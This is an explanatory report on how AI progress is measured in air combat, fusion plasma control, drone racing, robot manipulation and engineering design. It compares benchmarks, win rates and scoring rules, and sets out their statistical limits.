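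Several simulators are open to anyone. BVR Gym, from 2024, combines JSBSim aircraft with simulated missiles and rule-based opponents. The agent chooses a heading, altitude and throttle setting, and the simulator fires the missiles automatically. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), the agent also decides when to fire. Every 0.4 seconds it chooses whether to shoot and picks one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of 9 speed changes. A separate controller for each type of aircraft turns these changes into control-surface movements, so the agent does not have to learn basic flying first.

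Sun and Tan report how often trained agents beat a fixed, rule-based opponent in one-on-one fights. Each percentage below comes from 960 fights, which gives a sampling error of about three points either way.

| Aircraft | Agent trained only on the F-16 | Same agent, always with the F-16's controller | Agent trained on all five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% |
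| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% |

The same agent wins 22% of its fights in an F/A-18 and 80% in an F-22. With the wrong controller, it never wins in the F-22. A win rate therefore depends on the agent, aircraft, controller and opponent, and the agent may matter least. Sun and Tan recovered only totals from these experiments and say their results do not support a ranking of training methods. They also simplified the radars and missiles, and their models of electronic warfare, weather and terrain are incomplete.

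Other studies differ even in what ends a fight. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained agents for two-against-two fights that can end as soon as any aircraft is lost. Each aircraft has six missiles and stays at the same altitude. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) also uses two-against-two fights, but each aircraft has four missiles and the fight continues until one side has lost both aircraft or 15 minutes have passed. If time runs out, the side with more survivors wins. An agent that readily trades one aircraft for another could get quite different results under the two sets of rules.

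Dantas and colleagues could not compare their agents with earlier ones because most of those run on different, closed simulators. Instead, they had Brazilian fighter pilots review recordings, and the pilots recognised cooperative behaviour from their own training. This is useful evidence that the agents behave sensibly, but it does not show how often they would beat human pilots. Dantas and colleagues also warn that the agents' opponents never adapt, so an agent may learn to beat only one predictable enemy.

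*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agents won 80% of simulated ten-against-ten fights. Their opponents chose among attacking, engaging and defending with fixed probabilities, so the figure does not measure the agents against human pilots. The researchers have since connected the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, where people can fly against them from a mock cockpit. That would make a comparison with human pilots possible.

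### General-purpose models

All the agents so far are specialist systems. A dogfighting agent issues 50 commands a second, much faster than a large language model normally answers, so a general-purpose model is more likely to make plans for a faster system to carry out or to write a controller in advance.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) tests the planning approach in a team combat game without aircraft. A language model makes the plans, and policies trained by reinforcement learning carry them out. Over 1,000 games against a team that used reinforcement learning alone, the combined system won 67.0%, lost 19.2% and drew the rest. A team following hand-written rules did about as well against the same opponent, with 72.2% wins and 16.8% losses. When the rule-based team played the combined system, it had a small advantage that was not statistically significant (p = 0.103).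 Planning clearly helped, but the experiment did not show that a language model works better than good rules.

The choice of metric mattered too. The team without a planner had the best kill-to-death ratio but won the fewest games. Someone tracking this ratio over time could therefore have recorded a decline in skill as progress.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. The models get no emergency checklist and must rely on their knowledge of aviation and on what the simulator returns. Each model attempts every task three times, for 219 runs per model. Repeating the test with new models would show the trend in how well they handle emergencies, which is part of a pilot's job. It cannot rate their combat skill because the simulation has no enemy.

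### Why the milestones give no rate

The gaps between milestones in AI air combat depend heavily on how the programmes were run. An agent won in simulation in August 2020, agents flew a real jet 28 months later, and they fought a piloted F-16 nine months after that. The Gripen flights beyond visual range came another 20 months later. DARPA skipped a planned round of tests on smaller aircraft, which it says saved a year or more. Saab and Helsing went from conception to flight in under six months, which they attribute partly to the Gripen's software design. The dates alone do not distinguish a delay in AI from a delay in other work, such as building an interface for an aircraft.

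The tasks also changed at every step. If one agent won 90% of its dogfights in 2023 and another won 30% of its fights beyond visual range in 2025, the second could be more capable, because its task was harder, or much worse. Without a common opponent, there is no way to tell. Because of secrecy, even win rates like these are unavailable. Organisations also have more reason to announce successful flights than failed ones, which makes progress look smoother in public than it was.

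The sequence still has some value because it gives dates by which specific tasks had become possible, such as flying a fighter safely against a human opponent. It cannot show whether the agents of 2026 are slightly or far better than those of 2023.

### What a repeatable measure would need

A repeatable measure would start with a fixed pool of rule-based agents and trained agents from several years, varied enough that no single trick beats them all. Developers would need to save these agents unchanged, along with the aircraft model, controllers and rules. New agents would fight the pool every year and receive a rating. APL already had much of what this requires in 2020. Its training system kept a library of past agents and used Elo ratings to estimate their skill, though it was meant to train new agents, not to track progress across the field.

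The tester should keep some opponents secret from the teams. APL gave the AlphaDogfight teams its own agents to practise against before the first event, which is sensible for training but weakens a later test against similar agents. The tester should also draw new starting positions each time and have the two sides swap places, so that a lucky position does not decide the result.

Measuring a rating to within 25 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 decided fights against an equally good opponent. Against an opponent 800 points weaker it takes about 19,000, because the stronger agent almost never loses. The pool of opponents therefore needs new, stronger agents as the best agents improve, and it needs to keep the old ones so that new and old ratings stay on the same scale. Simulators make this many fights practical. BVR Sim runs one-on-one fights about 104 times faster than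 real time on a desktop processor, so 740 five-minute fights would take about 36 minutes, plus the time the agents need to compute their decisions.

Ratings can be used to compare agents with people only if the pool of opponents includes pilots. Several pilots, with a stated amount of practice, should fight the same agents in the same simulator, and some should return in later years. The tester should publish the results against each opponent as well as the overall rating, because an agent can beat most of the pool and still lose regularly to one kind of opponent.

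An air force could keep its agents secret and still report their progress. It could run them privately against a public pool of opponents, using an unclassified aircraft model like the one DARPA first chose in 2019, and publish only the yearly change in their rating. This would show outsiders how fast the agents were improving while revealing little about how they fight in a real aircraft.

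## Control of robots and physical processes

Air forces withhold most of their scores, but fusion laboratories and drone-racing teams publish theirs. Like the program for the water tank, the controllers in both fields read the sensors, choose an action, and repeat. This loop must run faster for equipment that can go wrong more quickly. The water tank program chose a new heater setting every second. One champion racing drone updates its motor commands 500 times a second, and the magnets around a fusion plasma may need 10,000 updates a second.

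When the aim is to hold a quantity at a target, the usual score is the tracking error, often as a root-mean-square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - y_i^{*}\right)^2}$$

Here y_i and y_i* are the measured and target values at moment i, and N is the number of measurements. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Testers instead measure success rate for robots that load dishwashers and lap time for racing drones. Tracking error and lap time don't show how often the equipment broke a safety limit or crashed, so testers need to count those events separately.

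### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Physicists want to try different plasma shapes because the shape affects how well the plasma keeps its heat. The conventional controller combines coil currents computed in advance, several PID controllers, and often another loop that estimates the plasma's shape in real time. Engineers have to redo much of the controller's design for each new shape.

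Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the whole arrangement with one neural network. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center tested it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Every tenth of a millisecond, the network read 34 wire loops, 38 magnetic probes and the currents in 19 control coils, then set the voltage of each coil. It had 50 microseconds for each calculation.

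The network learned in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, usually for one to three days. The reward combined all the targets into one number. If the plasma or the coils went outside set limits, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. On the real machine, a conventional controller formed each plasma and handed it over to the network, which ran without further tuning.

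In the basic test, the network raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA), stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and then reduced the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable, though they note that the required accuracy depends on the experiment. The network met both limits in this test and with four more difficult shapes:

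| Plasma | Current error (RMSE) | Shape error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (exhaust spread over several points) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The very tall plasma was hard to control because its vertical position was unstable. Small displacements grew at a rate of 1.4 kHz, or by a factor of about 2.7 every seven control steps. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably do this, but only with a lot of design work. The main advantage they claim is saving that work, which tracking error does not measure.

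The shape errors are also close to the limit of what the researchers could measure. They reconstructed the plasma's edge from magnetic readings after each experiment, with a typical accuracy of 1 cm. If a later controller reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.4 cm, it would be hard to tell how much of the gain was real.

Some quantities in the 2022 experiments stayed slightly off target. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center addressed this in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), reporting more accurate control on TCV and shorter training. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues worked instead on preventing an instability inside the plasma. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the first use of the method for magnetic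 control on DIII-D, an American tokamak. The controllers reached their targets from the first discharge without additional tuning.

By October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) also cited work on the Chinese machines EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U and on South Korea's KSTAR, although some of the EXL-50U work used a simulator. Other neural-network methods compete with reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with one such method, but leaves its routine use to future work.

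This is good evidence that learned controllers work on several machines, but it doesn't show the rate of progress, because the machines, plasma shapes and targets differ between experiments. TCV's operators could measure that rate fairly cheaply by repeating the five tests from 2022 with each new controller, and with a conventional one for comparison.

### Drone racing

Progress is better documented in drone racing, because people and AI systems fly the same course. The human pilots wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera. According to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), the winner of the first autonomous competition in 2016 passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds. In 2019, a professional pilot flew a course in 6 seconds, while the best autonomous drone took 11.

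In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe the first system to race drones at the level of human champions. Their drone, Swift, raced three champions in 2022 on a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and each race lasted three laps. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper.

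That makes 15 wins in 25 races, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. Swift could therefore compete with champions, but the results don't establish that it would beat them more often than not. Its speed is clearer, since it had the fastest race time by half a second and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. The other eight came from collisions, four with gates and four with the opponent, which Swift could not detect.

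The comparison was not quite even. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and its motion sensors gave it information the pilots lacked. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. The researchers also controlled the conditions and had used a motion-capture system on the track to collect training data.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from Delft University of Technology that won a drone-racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers built the drones and designed the track. They allowed each drone only one camera and its motion sensors, and banned external positioning systems. The race was two laps through 11 gates. In the knockout tournament against people, Delft's drone had a best official time of 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time was 19.14 seconds.

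The drone beat three former world champions in a row, but none of them finished the course in their race against it. In the final, the drone did not finish either. Two other AI teams did not finish their heats and lost to pilots who took more than 23 seconds. The tournament results therefore reflect crashes at least as much as speed.

*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won the January 2026 rematch, beating a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. They had won four races each before the drone clipped a gate in the last race, according to DroneDJ. The drone, pilot and track had all changed, so a chart of who won each event would misleadingly show AI overtaking people and then falling behind. According to Bernama, TII's fastest lap of the championship was 12.032 seconds and Delft's was 12.832. These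 single-lap times can't be compared with the two-lap times from 2025.

Top speed, at least, can be compared across the whole period. Bahnam and colleagues report that autonomous drones reached 0.6 metres per second in 2016, 9.2 in 2019, about 22 in 2022 and 28.2 in 2025. Speed more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, but rose by only 28% over the next three years. This slowdown may reflect the limits of the drones and the size of the halls rather than slower progress in AI, since human racers also reach about 28 metres per second.

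Finishing rates would be a more useful measure from here on. The Delft team trained several networks, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. Its most reliable network took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of its seven flights. A repeatable test could measure the fastest time a system achieves while finishing, say, 95% of its runs.

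### How a general-purpose model controls equipment

Swift and the TCV controller are specialist systems with small networks that respond in milliseconds or less. Large language models are usually too slow for this, as in air combat. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra tried to control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, and kept it walking for only five seconds.

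A model can avoid the problem by giving less frequent, higher-level commands. For example, it might choose where a robot's hand should go and leave ordinary software to work out the joint angles. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models at several levels of control, starting with direct motor commands. Alternatively, the model can write a program to control the equipment. It can then take minutes to think, because the finished program runs on its own at the speed the equipment needs.

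DroneBench tests this second approach. The aerospace engineer Holder built it in early 2026 from four tasks in drone software. In the first, an agent gets an unknown simulated system and has to make it reach any target. The agent can run Python code, write to its submission file, and submit it. It knows the requirements but can't see the grading code.

One solution is a PID controller, which sets the command u from the error e:

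$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The agent has to find the three constants K_p, K_i and K_d. A larger K_i removes a lasting error sooner but can make the system overshoot. The controller must cover 90% of the distance to the target within 1.25 seconds, overshoot by less than 25%, settle within 2.5 seconds, and finish within 1% of the target despite a constant disturbance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly tried constants one at a time, at random. The 4.6 models first worked out what type of system they were probably dealing with, then wrote code to search many combinations.

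In the second task, the agent writes a program that estimates a drone's position to within a metre from infrequent GPS readings and an accelerometer. In the third, the agent's controller must fly a simulated drone to within 10 cm of a target, even if the drone's weight or the strength of its motors is 10% off. In the fourth, the agent must train a vision model that steers by arrows in an image.

Holder reports that Claude's success rate rose from 20% to 60% in three months, and that Opus 4.6 passed every task at least some of the time. Holder was the only human tested, and needed an hour or two for most of the tasks. METR's trend would predict a success rate of nearly 80% for tasks of that length. Holder thinks the models do worse here than in pure software because most drone control code is in companies' private repositories, so little of it was in their training data. That is plausible,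 but four tasks timed by one engineer are not enough to establish a shortfall. The tests also don't use a real drone.

More recent models can combine code with direct control. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without moving a package, but across all the models, 90 attempts put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

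### The Robot Intelligence Index

Robot systems are difficult to compare over time because few of the many benchmarks keep adding new systems, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. The company Playground combines results from several benchmarks in its Robot Intelligence Index. On 23 November 2026, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* reported that general-purpose models held the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

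The index uses the same scale as Elo ratings, so a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. The reference system is π0, a robot-control model that led the index in October 2024 with a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2051, a lead of about 800 points, so its odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark are

$$10^{800/400} = 10^2 = 100 \text{ to } 1$$

According to Playground, the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. That is an increase from 24 rating points a month to just over 100.

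The fast trend covers only three months and comes mostly from two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points in eight days in November, which multiplied the leader's odds by five. The odds rose about ninefold over the three months, so everything else contributed a factor of less than two. Earlier progress was uneven too. In the year to August 2026, the odds rose only 2.4-fold, a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

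The jump appears to be real, though its pace is uncertain. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate on Ember-0, a 16-task test on real two-armed robots by the robotics company XDOF, rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 30 attempts per task, a gain this large is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

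Playground thinks AI companies have started training their models specifically to control robots. Among earlier language models, robot ratings closely followed coding ability, but GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict. Playground says public results can't yet show the cause. If the cause is new training on robot tasks, the first gains may have been the easiest, and extending the five-week trend for a year would be a mistake. But the companies may have only just begun such training, in which case several more jumps could follow.

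Odds of 100 to 1 are also little evidence that the leader is good enough to use, because π0 is now a weak opponent. In one part of a benchmark from NVIDIA, π0 succeeded in only 27 of 420 attempts. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best general-purpose model completes only 10% of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each success takes roughly half an hour and costs $115 in tokens, or about 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt. A factory would also have to pay somebody to clear up after the failures.

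Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Success rates can move much more slowly than ratings. In the fast projection, the best model's odds of beating π0 would double every five weeks and grow more than 1,300-fold in a year, while its odds of finishing a task would grow only 81-fold as its success rate rose from one in ten to nine in ten.

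Playground sells evaluations to companies that develop robot models, so it benefits from attention to its index and from the impression that the field is moving fast. This is a reason to check its figures against other tests, which vary a lot. On Robots' Last Exam, which uses real workplace scenarios such as making bubble tea and coffee, Fable and Astra both scored zero for manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Precision remains a weakness for many models. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

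Predictions of slow progress have also done badly. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoid robots and expected them to remain unsolved for years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

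The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a system developed in a simulator runs on real equipment. It arises because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong, or because real sensors are noisier, slower or more prone to error than simulated ones.

One way to narrow the gap is to correct the simulator with real data. Kaufmann and colleagues flew Swift around the track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own sensor readings, added the differences to the simulator as error models, and trained Swift further. This works well, but it requires access to the equipment and to the place where the equipment will be used.

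Another method is domain randomisation, which trains a controller in many slightly different simulated worlds. If θ stands for uncertain properties such as drag and motor strength, training looks for the policy π with the best average reward over random values of θ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

Bahnam and colleagues varied most properties of their drone by 40% or 50% when training their more cautious networks. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance within ranges they had seen in experiments. They also added realistic delays and noise, and penalised the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was poor. The DIII-D experiments showed that the simulator needed to reproduce changes in the plasma's internal properties as well as its magnetic shape, because this greatly affected the quality of control.

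A simulator can predict some measures of performance better than others. Bahnam and colleagues ran each of their networks 100 times in simulation, and the average completion times closely matched the real ones. Crash rates matched less well, and the simulator made the networks look safer than they were. All the networks finished about 90% of their simulated runs, but the simulator did not accurately model the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, which caused some of the real crashes.

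The gap between simulated and real scores affects estimates of the rate of progress if it changes over time. If every system lost a tenth of its score on real equipment, the growth rate would be the same in both settings. But better controllers often push the equipment harder, which can expose problems that do not appear with slower ones. The network that won the Abu Dhabi time trial crashed in two of its seven flights because aggressive flying, vibration and sensor noise together pushed the accelerometer to its 16 g limit, where its readings became unreliable. Simulated scores can therefore rise faster than real ones until engineers find and fix the new problem, as the Delft team did during the competition.

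Rankings from simulation seem to carry over to real robots better than absolute scores do. NVIDIA reports that the order of systems on its simulated benchmark correlates strongly with their order in RoboArena, a test on real robots. Rankings help a buyer choose between two systems, but alone they don't show whether either one works well enough or how fast systems are improving.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated and real tests in one benchmark, which should make the gap between simulated and real performance easier to track. Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9% on the simulated tasks, compared with a figure of one in ten on the real robots, but the real-robot figure covers only the hardest tasks, so much of the difference may come from the tasks. Measuring the gap directly would require running the same model on matched tasks in both settings.

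### Why industrial plants yield few public measurements

Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that real-robot tests are scarce because they are laborious, slow, unsafe at scale and hard to reproduce. These problems are probably worse in a chemical plant or refinery. XDOF can run 480 robot trials in a day on six workstations, where a dropped cup does little harm, but a plant owner has no reason to let an experimental controller fail even once.

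Fusion experiments avoid some of these problems. The main TCV tests lasted about a second each, so researchers could try one controller and then another, and publishing the results is part of their job. A commercial plant may run for months without stopping, and its data could reveal production costs, trade secrets or safety problems. Plants also differ in their equipment and raw materials, so their tracking errors would not necessarily be comparable even if the owners published them.

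Serious faults matter most, but they are also rare. A controller would have to handle 59 of them in a row to show with 95% confidence that it handles at least 95% of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A plant with one such fault a year would need 59 years to collect this evidence. A company with 59 similar plants could collect it in one year, provided that it recorded faults in the same way everywhere and didn't change the controller during that year. Outsiders would learn the result only if the company agreed beforehand to publish it whether or not the controller failed.

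## Engineering design

Designs can be tested safely in a simulator, so there are more public scores for design work than for plant control. Three benchmarks from September 2025 to October 2026 test how well general-purpose models design things such as circuits, trusses and building wiring. Each scores designs differently, and the scoring rule strongly affects how fast progress seems to be.

### Why designs are hard to score

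Unlike a maths problem, which usually has one right answer, a design brief has many acceptable ones. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank. Infinitely many controllers would meet the same requirements, so a grader has to work out how a design would behave instead of comparing it with an answer key.

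Requirements also conflict. *91% ≈ 0%？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, describes a cooling system whose designer saves money by choosing narrower pipes. Narrower pipes resist the flow more, so the system may need a stronger pump, and the savings then go on equipment and electricity. A grader who looked only at pipe prices would reward the wrong design.

Finally, one unsafe detail can make an otherwise good design unusable. If a cable tray runs through a sprinkler pipe, nobody can build the layout, even if every calculation is correct. A building that meets 91% of its safety requirements can't open, even though 91% would be a good exam score. Benchmark developers account for this with hard checks, but they disagree about how much credit a design should lose for failing one.

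### Testing designs by simulation

EngDesign, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control, structures, robotics and analog circuits (circuits that handle continuously varying signals). Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks, and faculty experts reviewed them. Every task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, which proves it is possible.

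The model returns its design in a fixed format, such as a list of parameters or code. A program then runs the design in an engineering simulator. It may use SPICE to calculate the voltages and currents in a circuit, or finite element analysis to divide a structural part into small pieces and calculate the stress in each. The program scores the design from 0 to 100 and passes it only if it meets every requirement.

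Guo and colleagues ran each model three times on each task. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 15.7% of the time, o1 29.2% and o3 34.4%. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the pass rate more than doubled in 11 months on the same tasks with the same grader. With about 100 tasks, the sampling error is up to 9 points either way. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is too large to be mostly luck, but the gain from o1 to o3 could be.

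The gain was also uneven. In digital hardware design, o3 passed 20.5% of the time, half of o1's 41.0%. No model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks.

Extra attempts helped as much as a year of new models. In a separate test on 71 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues showed each model its previous design and the grader's results, then asked for a better one. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. Engineers also simulate and revise their work, so this test is closer to normal practice than a single attempt. However, the feedback came from the same program that decided the final result, whereas an engineer cannot see in advance how a bridge will perform in a real storm.

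Guo and colleagues also classified the errors of three models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about two-thirds of the errors came from missing engineering knowledge or violated constraints. Arithmetic accounted for no more than 9% of any model's errors.

### Improving a design that already works

EngDesign's main test gives a model a written brief and a single attempt at each design. *Frontier-Eng* (April 2026) instead gives an agent a working but mediocre design and a fixed number of attempts to improve it. Its 47 tasks include making a truss lighter, speeding up code for graphics processors and raising the yield of a chemical reaction.

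In one task, the agent must charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible. It starts from a constant current and looks for a better sequence of currents. The simulator rejects any sequence that breaks the limits on voltage, temperature, ageing or lithium plating (metal building up inside the cell). Each attempt t therefore gets two results: v_t, which is 1 if the design passes every hard check and 0 if not, and a score s_t, which counts only if v_t is 1. After B attempts, the agent's result is its best feasible score:

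$$s^{*} = \max_{0 \le t \le B,\; v_t = 1} s_t$$

Attempts that fail a hard check earn nothing and still use up the budget.

Across eight models, the developers found that improvements became both rarer and smaller as the attempts went on. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, and their size fell roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of improvements so far. To see what this implies, suppose that the chance of an improvement on attempt t is exactly 1/t. The expected number of improvements in B attempts is then

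$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{B} \approx \ln B + 0.58$$

This comes to about 3 improvements in 10 attempts, 5 in 100 and 7 in 1,000. If the first improvement is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, three improvements add up to 1.8 points and seven to 2.6. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 would therefore increase the total gain by only about 40%.

The falling frequency does not show that the agents learned from their earlier attempts, because independent attempts would produce the same pattern. Each of the first t attempts would be equally likely to be the best, so the chance that attempt t was the best so far would also be 1/t. The comparison of search methods is better evidence. *Frontier-Eng* reports that running several searches in parallel produced more varied designs, but that long chains of revisions remained crucial for the hardest improvements.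 If the agents had ignored their earlier results, long chains would have had no advantage.

The number of attempts affects model comparisons most when that number is small. Giving the older model three attempts and the newer one ten would exaggerate progress more than giving them 300 and 1,000.

Frontier-Eng is less useful for measuring a rate of progress across models. Its tasks have different units, such as kilograms of steel and seconds of computing time, so it ranks the models on each task and combines the ranks. GPT-5.4 did best overall. But ranks show only the order of the models, so they would stay the same if every model's designs improved by the same amount next year.

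Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, describe Frontier-Eng as close to saturation because the best agent beats the starting design on 46 of 47 tasks (97.9%). This mainly shows that the starting designs are easy to beat. By this measure, a truss that is 1% lighter counts the same as one that is 15% lighter. Many of the tasks have no known best solution, so the scores themselves can still rise. Researchers could track progress on Frontier-Eng by recording these scores for each task and holding the number of attempts constant.

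### Working from a project folder

Researchers at Google built *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE) with the data company Mercor. It has 85 tasks in mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering. For each task, an AI agent gets a project folder with an average of 61 files, including drawings, spreadsheets, emails and outdated versions of documents. It must work out which documents apply and produce something a client would pay for, such as a cable schedule or a 3D model.

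Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks. In one, the agent checks a cost estimate against the drainage drawings and writes a memo with the corrected figures. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then marks the work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the memo gives the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70.

The other 41 tasks are co-authored. Engineers wrote the briefs, AI agents built the folders and grading programs, and engineers checked the results. Han and colleagues score most of these tasks with the formula

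$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,G\,O'$$

Here p is the fraction of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if it passes every hard check for safety and feasibility, and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the quality of the design, often its cost. If c is the cost of the agent's design and c_bound is a proven lower limit on the cost of any compliant design, then

$$O = \frac{c_{\text{bound}}}{c}, \qquad O' = \frac{O - O_{\text{naive}}}{1 - O_{\text{naive}}}$$

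with O′ limited to the range from 0 to 1. O_naive is the value of O for a compliant design that nobody has tried to optimise.

Suppose no compliant cable layout can cost less than $100,000, a naive layout costs $160,000, and the agent's layout costs $125,000. Then O is 0.8, O_naive is 0.625, and O′ is 0.47. If the agent's layout meets all 30 of its constraints, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.47, or 68%. If it fails one hard check, it loses the whole second term and scores 39%.

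A failed hard check in PLE therefore lowers the score less than in the water tank example, where it reduced the score to zero. The unsafe layout's 39% is only one point below the 40% that a safe but naive layout would score. A few tasks are stricter. In one, the agent routes cables, pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets, and a single serious collision between them makes the score zero.

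Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses, with three runs per task. These are the best mean scores of the leading models:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | $17.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3% | $9.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.2% | not given here |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43.2% | $8.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.6% | not given here |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.9% | not given here |
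| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.2% | $2.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | not given here |

The order of the top two is uncertain. Seven harnesses were available for Claude Opus 5.5 but only one, OpenAI's Codex, for GPT-6 Astra. When both used Codex, they were only one point apart. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the engineer-written tasks. When Han and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the judge instead, Gemini's score on these tasks rose 2.3 points more than Claude's, which suggests that models slightly favour their own work.

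雷峰网 also gives a score of 48.3%, but for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 56 tasks that Google is keeping private. Since the model scored 50.6% on all 85 tasks, this implies about 55% on the 29 public ones. A later model tested only on the public tasks would therefore seem to improve on Claude Opus 5.5's overall score even if it was no better.

The table gives some evidence of pace because all the models were tested on the same tasks. Google's score tripled from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's rose by 8 points from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5, but part of that gain may come from how Han and colleagues built the co-authored tasks. They used Claude Opus 5 as the trial solver and made tasks harder when it did too well, which probably lowered its score more than its successor's.

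Han and colleagues did not test the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models may already score above 50.6%. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models, including Tencent's Hy4, on PLE entirely on the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside groups can therefore add models to the series without waiting for Google.

### How hard checks make progress look sudden

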